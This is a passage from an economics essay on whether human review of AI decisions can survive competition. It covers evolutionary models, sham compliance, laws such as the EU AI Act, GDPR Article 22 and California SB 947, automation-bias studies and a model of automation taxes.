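This charge aims at efficiency rather than parity. If an unreviewed claim did only 40 cents of harm, the efficient charge would leave the delegating firms in the running example with a profit of $1.60 a claim, and reviewing firms would keep losing market share. An economist might well call that the right result. Someone who values review because it keeps institutions dependent on people would want the planner to count the loss of that dependence as harm too. Sandholm's extension allows this in principle, provided that total payoffs including the harm remain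 concave, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure the loss.

#### Where the theorem fits selection badly

In the replicator dynamic, the standard equation for selection, an action's share grows at a rate proportional to that share and to how far the action's payoff exceeds the average. An action that nobody uses can therefore never return, however high its payoff would be, and Sandholm's theorem holds under this dynamic only if every action has some users at the start. For insurance, this suggests that a charge introduced after the last reviewing insurer has closed might have no effect until somebody founded a new one.

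Sandholm also holds the number of agents of each type fixed. His agents change what they do, but they don't grow or go bankrupt. He argues that the price scheme still works well when the make-up of the population changes. That seems right for gradual changes, but the theorem doesn't cover an industry in which some types of firm multiply.

Concavity is natural where agents get in one another's way and tends to fail where they help one another. Delegation may well be partly of the second kind. Software for claims handling presumably gets better as more insurers buy it, and experienced adjusters are easier to hire while many firms employ them. An industry can then have several stable outcomes, some much worse than others, and a price that reflects current harm may keep it in a bad one. In *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (2005), Sandholm deals with this by assuming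 that agents usually choose their best option but occasionally choose another. If such errors are rare enough, agents facing his prices behave efficiently the vast majority of the time in the long run. But leaving a bad outcome may require many firms to err in the same direction at about the same time, so the long run could be too long to matter for policy.

#### Polluting firms, and what the planner must see

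Sandholm's closest parallel to delegation is an industry in which firms choose between two technologies that pollute by different amounts. The planner taxes each unit of output at the current marginal damage of the technology that produced it. *An Evolutionary Approach to Pollution Control in Competitive Markets* (Lahkar and Ramani, 2021) applies the method to many small firms that sell the same product, differ in their private costs and choose how much to produce. A firm that produces $x$ does external damage $s(x)$, and the planner charges it that amount.

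Under this tax, the firms' incentives lead to a single equilibrium, which maximises consumer surplus (what buyers would have paid beyond the price) plus profits minus damage. Lahkar and Ramani include consumer surplus because maximising the firms' payoffs alone would produce a monopoly's output. Firms reach the equilibrium from any starting point under several standard models of adjustment, and under the replicator dynamic if every output level has some firms at the start. The planner doesn't need to know the demand curve or any firm's costs, but has to observe every firm's output and keep revising each firm's tax bill.

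The damage function must also be the same for all firms. Otherwise, as Lahkar and Ramani point out, the planner would have to know each firm's type. Carbon dioxide meets this condition because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it, but the harm from an unreviewed insurance claim depends on how good the insurer's AI is, which an outside authority would struggle to find out.

An even larger difficulty is that all these results assume the planner can see actions. Sandholm's planner can always charge agents for what they do, even if it knows nothing about who they are or what they want. Human review is harder for an authority to observe, because an inspector who opens a claim file may find only a name and a date as evidence of it.

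### Evolutionary models of AI regulation

Several research groups have modelled AI regulation itself as an evolutionary process. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, set up three populations. AI companies produce true or false information, users adopt it or ignore it, and regulators either regulate or don't. Within each population, a strategy spreads if it pays better than the average. The share $x$ of companies producing true information changes according to

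$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\left[\,y(R_1+L_1) + zF(1+\alpha) - C_1\right]$$

where $y$ is the share of users who adopt and $z$ the share of regulators who regulate. Producing true information costs $C_1$. Companies earn $R_1$ when users adopt true information and lose $L_1$ in reputation when users adopt false information. Regulators pay truthful companies a reward $F$ and fine the others $\alpha F$. True information spreads when the bracket is positive, which amounts to a parity condition, with the market's and the regulators' incentives on one side and the cost of behaving well on the other.

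In their main test of starting conditions, Li and colleagues ran the model from 64 starting points, with each of the three shares at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. They set the cost at 10 and the market's incentives at 6. When the fine was no larger than the reward, at one or two units each, every run ended with companies producing only false information and users staying away, although regulators remained active. When the fine was ten times the reward, every run ended with truthful companies, active regulators and users who adopted the information.

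Both results depend on whether the regulators' incentives can cover the cost of 10 without help from users. The reward and fine add up to 2 or 4 in the weak runs, which is too little once users have left, and to 11 or 22 in the strong runs, which is enough.

The simulations skip the range between these settings, which may matter most for policy. While users are adopting, the market supplies 6 of the 10 needed, so anything above 4 from regulators keeps companies truthful. After users have left, regulators must supply more than 10. Between 4 and 10, both outcomes are stable, and the starting point determines which one the model reaches. Keeping a good state therefore takes a much smaller incentive than restoring one. The same may be true of human review. A modest charge might be enough to sustain it while customers still pay extra for it, but not after they have stopped expecting it.

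Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives alone can curb misinformation effectively, which seems stronger than their equations support. In the strong runs, the regulators' incentives alone exceed the full cost of truthfulness. Under the paper's stability conditions, truthful production can also persist without regulation if the market's incentives exceed that cost. The model does show that two incentives can be enough together when each is too small alone.

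The numbers are illustrative, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-mixed population and simplified rewards and punishments. For delegation, the more serious simplification is that a company producing false information under regulation is always caught and fined. Each population also has only two strategies, so the model cannot include a company that passes off false information as true.

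In other models, detection or enforcement is less automatic. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users choose how often to check on a developer, and each check has a cost. AI became both safe and widely adopted only when the penalty for unsafe development exceeded the extra cost of safety and users could afford to check at least occasionally. Otherwise developers made unsafe systems, which users either adopted anyway or avoided.

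Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, drop the assumption that regulators will enforce the rules. In their model, regulators pay for effective oversight and earn a bonus only when they catch an unsafe developer. If commentators investigate only developers, the model's payoffs imply that an idle regulator does better than a diligent one once every developer is safe, because audits cost money and find nothing. The diligent regulator can do better if commentators investigate regulators instead and users refuse to adopt AI that an idle regulator oversees.

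### Sham compliance as a third type

Once an authority attaches money to a test, a third kind of firm can appear, one that practises sham compliance by passing the test without doing what the test is for. In Sober's school example, the reading test admits children who can read. If children could also pass by memorising the page, and memorising were easier than learning to read, the class would gradually fill with children who had memorised it.

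If a law charges insurers $1 for every claim that lacks a reviewer's signature, an insurer can avoid the charge by paying a clerk 10 cents a claim to sign without reading.

| Firm | Cost per claim under the law | Profit per claim | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | $9.00 | $1.00 | 10% |
| Delegates openly and pays the charge | $9.00 | $1.00 | 10% |
| Delegates and signs | $8.10 | $1.90 | 19% |

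The charge meets the parity condition exactly for firms that delegate openly, but it barely affects firms that sign without reading. If the firms that held 10% of the market before the law all start signing without reading, they reach half the market after about 28 years, compared with 25 without the law.

This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Insurers will differ in how long their reviewers spend on a file. A firm that halves the time spends about 50 cents a claim on review and grows 15% a year, and a firm that halves it again grows even faster. Reviewers still sign every file, so official statistics could show that people review all claims while they actually read less each year. Some managers would sincerely call this efficiency, and for routine claims they might be right.

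A useful test therefore has to cost a sham firm more than it costs an honest one, by at least as much as the sham firm saves. Bostrom makes a related point about how future agents might prove their qualities to each other. Auditors could verify a quality by direct inspection, and the resulting signal could take few resources to produce honestly as long as it took many to fake. A signature fails the test because it costs the honest insurer almost nothing and the sham insurer 10 cents, and the difference has to be $1.

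More paperwork can increase a sham firm's cost advantage. Suppose the law replaced the signature with a written explanation. Writing it would take an honest reviewer 60 cents' worth of time, while an AI system could produce it for 5 cents. Honest handling would then cost $9.60 and sham handling $8.05, so the sham firm's advantage would grow from 90 cents to $1.55.

Fines can close the gap if inspectors can recognise a sham review. If they examine one claim in a hundred and spot half of the shams they see, they catch one sham in two hundred. The fine then has to be $180 a claim to cancel the 90-cent advantage on a $10 service. If they examined one claim in ten, an $18 fine would be enough.

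### Four evasion routes

In sham compliance, a firm evades a measure by imitating a compliant firm. This is different from the copying of successful rivals that spreads delegation. Sham compliance works best where the authority can see a record of the required act but not the act itself.

A firm can also escape a rule by reclassification, which means describing or arranging its work so that the rule's definition no longer covers it. If a law applies to decisions on claims, an insurer's AI can issue "provisional offers" that become final after a week. If the law applies to insurers, an outside software company can settle the claims. Reclassification may be legal, and inspectors who check records against the definition will find nothing wrong. Broadening the definition helps, but it also brings in firms that nobody meant to cover. For example, a rule that covered every automatic payment would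 probably apply to a bakery's standing order for flour.

An insurer can evade the rule by moving its claims handling, or its whole business, to a place where the rule doesn't apply. The activity then continues elsewhere instead of stopping, which economists call leakage. Authorities can reduce leakage by regulating what firms may sell to local customers, wherever the firms do the work, but they then have to judge whether someone in another country really read the claim file.

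Capture means getting the rule changed. The insurer might persuade a ministry to count checking a monthly sample of claims as review, or to let the insurer's own AI certify the reviews. One of Bostrom's reasons for distrusting free markets here is that the more efficient types, once powerful, may influence governments to pass laws that unfairly favour them.

These routes have to be considered together, because an intervention's effective size is the cost of the cheapest way round it. Suppose the charge is $1, and that it costs an insurer 10 cents a claim to fake a review, 25 cents to reclassify the work and 40 cents to move it abroad. If better inspection raises the cost of faking from 10 to 90 cents, the intervention's effective size rises only to 25 cents, because firms start reclassifying. Delegating firms that find this route grow 17.5% a year instead of 19%. Those that don't find it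 grow more slowly, so the industry drifts towards the cheapest route still open, even if most managers never look for one.

The cost of capture, by contrast, hardly depends on the number of claims. A $200,000 campaign to weaken the definition of review comes to 20 cents a claim if delegating firms handle a million claims a year and 2 cents if they handle ten million. If an intervention falls short of parity, its repeal therefore becomes more affordable for its opponents each year. They also have to agree on who pays, since a weaker definition benefits every delegating insurer whether or not it contributed. This may delay the campaign until one firm is large enough to pay for it alone.

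## Rules that require every competitor to keep human review

An insurer that keeps human reviewers because it believes in them pays $9 to handle a claim, while its delegating rivals pay $8 and grow twice as fast. If the law requires every insurer to have a person review every claim, they all pay $9, earn $1 on a $10 claim and grow 10% a year. This closes the growth gap without a subsidy, and nobody has to win over managers, customers or investors. The Staffordshire potters wanted something like this in 1863, when they told the government that they could not hold each other to an agreement.

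A universal rule still hurts some firms more than others. Review that costs $1 adds 10% to the price of a $10 service but 50% to the price of a $2 one, such as settling claims for cracked phone screens. A rule that covered everything would therefore cause the largest percentage price increases for services where mistakes matter least. That may be one reason actual laws cover short lists of decisions.

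Firms can also compete on how cheaply they comply with the rule. An insurer whose clerks sign claims without reading them pays only $8.10 a claim, so sham review restores 90 cents of the $1 cost gap that the rule closed.

### How large the fines must be

Suppose inspectors examine one claim in 1,000, chosen at random, and always recognise a fake review. An insurer that fakes 1,000 reviews saves $900, and the inspectors catch one of them on average. Honest firms will grow faster only if the fine for each fake caught exceeds $900, which is ninety times the price of the service.

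Real inspectors make mistakes in both directions. If they examine a share $a$ of claims, recognise a share $r$ of the shams and wrongly condemn a share $f$ of the honest reviews, the fine that equalises growth is

$$F = \frac{0.90}{a(r-f)}$$

If inspectors examine one claim in 1,000, recognise half the sham reviews and mistake a tenth of honest reviews for shams, the fine is $2,250. The honest insurer pays an average of 22.5 cents a claim in undeserved fines, and it grows 7.75% a year instead of 10%. If inspectors can't tell real reviews from shams, so that $r$ equals $f$, no fine is large enough.

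More inspection would allow smaller fines, but it is expensive. If examining one claim takes an hour of an inspector's time at $50, examining one claim in 1,000 costs an average of 5 cents per claim across the industry. Examining one in ten costs $5 per claim, five times as much as the human review itself.

A better method may be to sample a firm's files and extrapolate. Contractors for Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, do this when they examine some of a clinic's bills and reclaim the estimated total overpayment. If inspectors visited one insurer in ten each year, examined a hundred files and fined it for the estimated number of sham reviews, a fine of $9 per sham review would be enough. This still assumes that inspectors can recognise a sham review.

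### The legal duties in late 2026

#### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or score people's credit. Article 14, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), interpret its output, override it and stop it.

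These rules don't require anyone to check each output before it takes effect, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. There, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26(2) also places duties on the firm that uses the system, which must give overseers competence, training, authority and support, according to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*. The article does not list time, although a court could interpret support to include it. One trained person with a stop button, watching a system that decides thousands of cases an hour, might satisfy both articles without reviewing anything in the sense used here.

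The insurance example also falls outside these duties, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not decisions about whether to pay a claim for a flooded kitchen.

These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and because keeping the old date would raise firms' costs.

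The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market by the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers can keep selling new copies of an old model without meeting the new requirements. This gives them a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, and their customers may pay less than those who buy a newer system with proper oversight built in. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

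Once the duties apply, the maximum fine for breaking them will be €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the example, sham review saves 90 cents on $10 of turnover, or 9%. For any firm with a turnover above about €167 million, the maximum fine would be less than one year's saving, even if inspectors caught it every year. A real insurer pays out most of its turnover in claims, so review is a smaller share of turnover and the maximum fine would be larger relative to the saving. The example is closer to a contractor that only handles claims. For small firms the cap is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". Since those categories depend partly on headcount, a firm that has replaced its staff with AI will stay in them for longer.

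Compliance is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may reveal little about whether oversight works, and experiments with real overseers, which are expensive and depend on the setting. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for concentrating on developers, since the design of the work and its context also cause over-reliance.

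#### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

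An insurer would probably rely on the contract exception, and a person would then review a claim only when someone asked. If one claimant in fifty asks, and each review costs $5 because the file has to be reopened, the average cost is 10 cents a claim. The delegating insurer grows 19% a year instead of 20%. The right to ask for review may matter a good deal to the claimants who use it, but it barely affects which firms grow.

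The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a person for show. European data protection authorities warned in guidelines they endorsed in 2018 that a firm cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision.

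The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would let firms get round the article by splitting a decision between a machine that scores at one company and a person who approves at another.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had reached a similar result in April 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the judges found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic.

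In both cases the judges looked at whether the person had any influence on the outcome. That is a better test than whether a person signed off, but it is hard for outsiders to apply because a careful reviewer would also agree with a very accurate system almost every time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a firm could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

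#### California's rule on dismissals

California's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, employers that rely "primarily" on such a system have further duties. A person must corroborate the decision using the information behind the output or other material, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on a system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact.

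The law requires more than a signature, as TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* also stresses. The notice requirement may be more useful, because it lets a dismissed worker check the corroboration. The worker knows whether they were absent on the day in question and has every reason to complain if the corroboration is wrong. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis, provided for enforcement by the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor, with penalties and civil lawsuits.

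The weak point is that the duties to corroborate a system's output and notify the worker depend on how heavily the employer relied on that output. An employer that claims its manager treated it as one consideration among several owes neither, and the worker may never learn that a system was involved. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes the same distinction between relying solely and relying primarily. Corroboration can also be circular, because the software that recommends a dismissal may also have written the productivity log that the manager checks it against.

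SB 947 is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, as well as independent contractors. HR Dive reported that he objected to the earlier bill's "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. Alongside SB 947, he signed a related bill that stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

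| Rule | Decisions covered | What a person must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Be able to monitor, override and stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Usually, intervene if the person affected asks | May 2018 |
| California SB 947 | Dismissal and discipline of employees | Corroborate the output if the employer relied primarily on it | July 2027 |

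### What happened to New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 offers some of the best evidence on how firms respond to rules of this kind, although it requires bias audits rather than human review. Employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants must commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

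For their 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software.

That definition depends on how people use the tool. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, but the final law covers only those that substantially assist or replace human decision-making. The city's rules narrowed this further, to cases where the employer relies only on the tool's score, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters consider the score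 along with everything else is outside the law, even if they never disagree with it, so employers can avoid the law by claiming to have human review.

Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that an audit published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to an IT company's post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, where the auditors found at least 17. The post also reports that the city had received two complaints in two years, and that operators sent only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the right place. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the city agreed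 to most of the recommended changes.

If the city's inspectors examine one sham review in 1,000 and recognise one in 17 of the breaches they examine, the fine in the insurance example has to rise from $900 to $15,300. Local Law 144 sets fines of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, though each day can count as a separate violation.

Relying on complaints weakens enforcement further, because a candidate who never received a notice doesn't know that software scored them. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) suggests that failures often go unseen in well-organised administrations, where staff and systems absorb errors before they reach the public. It compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds fewer publicly recorded AI failures where state capacity and digitalisation are higher, after controlling for the growth of the AI sector. However, the data would look much the same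 if capable administrations simply failed less often.

A published audit is cheap and anyone can look for it online. Human review costs more and happens out of public view, so compliance with a review rule could easily be worse than compliance with an audit rule.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Suppose firms do comply, and a person looks at each output. Experiments suggest that people miss many of an AI system's errors.

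In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

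Training helps less than the AI Act's emphasis on awareness might suggest. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors given sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the doctors still scored around 62% on those cases, so they caught many of the errors.

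More accurate AI can make human reviewers less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés each, giving some recruiters an AI assistant that was right 85% of the time and others one that was right 75% of the time. The recruiters with the better assistant put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately. Spatola reports a similar effect over time in his own research (*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, 2026). People who received direct answers came to rely on them more, and when the system later made mistakes, they missed even obvious ones.

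A simple explanation for much of this is that errors become rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. An insurance reviewer whose AI makes an error in one claim in a hundred is in a similar position.

These studies mostly test people on systems that the researchers have made wrong, so reviewers face errors more often than they would in practice. Reviewers may also overrule correct outputs. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to gain where people were better than the AI and lose where the AI was better. In those latter cases, a rule requiring review makes decisions less accurate and more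 expensive, so its defenders need other grounds, such as keeping institutions dependent on people who can object.

### What makes review real

The most basic condition is that reviewers have enough time. In the example, review adds $1 to the cost of each claim, which pays for two minutes of work by a reviewer who costs $30 an hour. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A rule could set a minimum time per claim or a maximum number of claims per reviewer, but time records are only weak evidence of reading, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

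Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without suffering for it. In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could receive. Job centre staff could change the category, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, they did so in 0.58% of cases. Staff had little time and worried about having to justify a change to their supervisors. Niu argues that approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it, so a busy official has good reason to approve.

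One way to reduce reviewers' over-reliance on AI is to have them reach their own view first. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs like this reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. Participants liked these designs less. The designs also take more time, because the reviewer does the whole job and not only the check.

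Planting errors may be the most promising approach. Airport screening software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. An insurance regulator could similarly send each insurer fictitious claims that its AI is likely to get wrong. Suppose 20 of the resulting wrong decisions reach an insurer's reviewers each year. If careful reviewers catch 60% of errors, the chance that they catch fewer than five of the 20 is about one in 3,000. Twenty test cases would therefore distinguish them from clerks who sign everything, and so catch none, more reliably than inspecting thousands of signatures would. Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert.

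Insurers would try to spot the fictitious claims, so the regulator would have to make them convincing. An insurer might also run a second AI system to look for errors and have its clerks correct whatever that system flagged, which would let it pass the test without anyone reading a claim. The rule would then protect claimants against wrong decisions but fail in its other purpose of keeping human review.

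### Requiring a person to be present

Some rules require only that a person be present, so inspectors don't have to judge the review itself. At a petrol station, for example, an inspector can see whether an attendant is pumping the fuel. Cheating also saves the station little, because an idle attendant costs as much as a working one.

New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, and Oregon introduced a similar ban in 1951. Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo estimated in 2000 that the bans raised retail prices by 3 to 5 cents a gallon. Vitor Melo found that prices fell by roughly 4 cents when Oregon relaxed its ban in some rural counties in 2018. Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek found in 2017 that American self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than comparable full-service ones. The rule seems to preserve some jobs at a cost of 1 or 2% of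 the price, whereas review in the insurance example costs 10%.

Oregon ended its statewide ban on self-service petrol in August 2023, after stations had struggled to find staff. Stations in more populous counties must still keep at least as many attended pumps as self-service ones, at the same price. New Jersey kept its ban, and drivers there appear to want it. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73% preferred having someone else pump their petrol. The cost is small, every station pays it and customers notice the service. These are probably about the best conditions a rule of this kind can have.

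Since September 2025, Long Beach, California, has required shops to provide one employee with no other duties for every three self-checkout machines. Some supermarkets, including Vons stores, responded by closing their machines but kept the shops open. It is hard to tell how many jobs this saved, since shoppers can drive to a neighbouring city.

A rule requiring a second person can take years to pass when the case for it is uncertain, as happened on American railways. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration, the American rail safety regulator, proposed a minimum of two crew members on most trains, while admitting that it had no conclusive data on whether one-person crews were less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, a court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and the regulator issued a two-person rule in 2024. Crews are expensive, and John Bitzan and Theodore Keeler estimated that removing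 the caboose (the crew's carriage at the back of a freight train) and its staff had cut the large railways' costs by 5% to 8%. A rule that raises costs only for trains also favours lorries, so a universal rule has to cover the substitutes for a service as well as the firms that provide it.

There is little to measure for lorries themselves. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in heavy autonomous vehicles, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. Aurora, a developer of self-driving lorries, began driverless deliveries in Texas in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the manufacturer, PACCAR. Aurora said the observer did not operate the vehicle.

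As the observer in the lorry shows, a person can be present without influencing anything, so a rule requiring presence is a poor substitute for review if the aim is to catch wrong decisions. It is better at keeping organisations dependent on people. A New Jersey petrol station that cannot find an attendant cannot sell petrol, and Oregon had to suspend its own ban on self-service for a time in spring 2020, when the pandemic left stations short of staff.

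### Ways round a universal rule

The main weakness of rules that require human judgement is that organisations can fake it. Unless errors are planted to test reviewers or someone has a motive to complain, inspectors have little evidence to work with, and the fines needed to make up for this are larger than most legislatures would accept. Rules that require a person to be present are hard to fake, because pretending to comply costs nearly as much as complying.

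Reclassification threatens both. New York's employers could leave the law's scope by describing the recruiter as the decision-maker, and California's may be able to do so by denying that they relied "primarily" on a system. Under the AI Act, a developer may decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. It must document that assessment and register the system, but the 2026 amendment reduced the information it must register. The SCHUFA judgment shows that courts can close such gaps, though the case took years and closed only one.

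Whether a firm can escape a rule by relocating depends on whether the rule applies based on where its customers are. The GDPR and the AI Act reach many firms abroad that serve people in the EU, so an insurer gains little by moving its headquarters. It can still move the reviewers. If a reviewer in another country costs $6 an hour, two minutes of review costs 20 cents and the claim costs $8.20 to handle. That insurer grows 18% a year, while rivals who pay local wages grow 10%. It may still be obeying the rule if the reviewers have the authority to overturn decisions and know enough about local kitchens. But the rule then protects human review without protecting the firms that used to do it. Rules that require an attendant or a shop assistant to be present don't have this problem, because the work has to be done on site.

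Capture is harder to judge, because lawmakers may have good reasons for weakening a rule. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), and the law that passed was much narrower than the one Newsom had vetoed. The EU postponed its rules before they applied to anyone. A mandate is also more vulnerable than a measure that builds up gradually, because a single amendment can remove the protection from every firm that keeps human review.

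Who would lobby for such an amendment depends on how well the rule works. Under a strict rule, insurers that expect to do well with unsupervised AI will want it repealed, and those that expect to lose will defend it, as the large potteries may have done. Under a rule that requires only a signature, firms practising sham review do best if the rule stays and nobody tightens it, because they pay 10 cents a claim for the signature while their honest rivals pay $1 for real review.

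## Taxes and liability for unsupervised automation

A mandate forbids firms to drop human review, whereas a tax lets them drop it for a charge. Under a tax, an insurer can keep reviewers on the claims where they are worth the money and delegate the rest. How large the charge should be depends on the harm it is meant to address. One possible harm is wrong decisions, but the most fully worked-out recent argument for taxing automation is instead that people who lose their jobs buy less.

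### The model in "The AI Layoff Trap"

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model $N$ identical firms selling the same product. At first, workers do all of each firm's tasks for a wage $w$ per task. AI can do a task for $c$, so automating it saves $s = w - c$. Each firm chooses the share $\alpha$ of its tasks to automate. It automates the easiest tasks first, so each further task costs more to integrate. Averaged over all the firm's tasks, the integration cost is $\frac{k}{2}\alpha^2$ per task.

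Workers spend a share $\lambda$ of their income on the industry's product, while owners, in the basic version, spend nothing on it. New jobs or benefits replace a share $\eta$ of the wages that displaced workers lose. Each automated task therefore costs the industry as a whole

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

in sales. The firms produce equal amounts and split the industry's revenue equally, so a firm that automates a task keeps the entire saving $s$ but bears only $\ell/N$ of the lost sales. It goes on automating until the next task is no longer worth the trouble, which happens when $s - \ell/N = k\alpha$. If the firms chose one rate together, to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss $\ell$. The two rates, and the gap between them, are

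$$\alpha^{NE} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha^{CO} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}, \qquad \alpha^{NE}-\alpha^{CO} = \frac{\ell(1-1/N)}{k}$$

as long as both rates lie between no automation and full automation. A monopolist has no gap, because it bears all the lost sales itself. The gap widens as the number of firms grows.

Automation by rivals also reduces a firm's revenue, but by an amount the firm cannot influence. The rate $\alpha^{NE}$ is therefore a strictly dominant strategy, meaning it is the firm's best choice whatever the others do. Suppose there are two firms and no integration costs, and that automating a task saves 40 cents but costs the industry 70 cents in sales, split equally between the firms. If one firm automates, it gains 5 cents a task and its rival loses 35. If both automate, both lose 30. Each would still rather automate, since it would lose 35 cents if it held back while the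 other automated. Both firms can foresee these losses, but that doesn't change their best choice.

Their illustrative parameters put the cost of AI at 30% of the wage, the share of income that workers spend in the sector at a half, and the share of lost income that workers recover at 30%. With a wage of $1 a task, automation saves 70 cents and costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × $1 = 35 cents in sales. When there are many firms, each one ignores practically all of that 35 cents, and the industry automates at twice the efficient rate. If $k$ is also $1, the accounts per original task look like this:

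| | Firms choose together | Each firm chooses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 35% | 70% |
| Wages saved | 24.5 cents | 49 cents |
| Integration cost | 6.1 cents | 24.5 cents |
| Lost sales | 12.3 cents | 24.5 cents |
| Change in profit | +6.1 cents | 0 |

With these numbers, competition drives the firms to automate until they are no better off than if none had automated, and workers lose far more income than they needed to. "Efficient" here means only that total profit is as high as possible, so a planner who also cared about workers' incomes would want less automation than 35%.

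The remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the part of the loss that falls on rivals:

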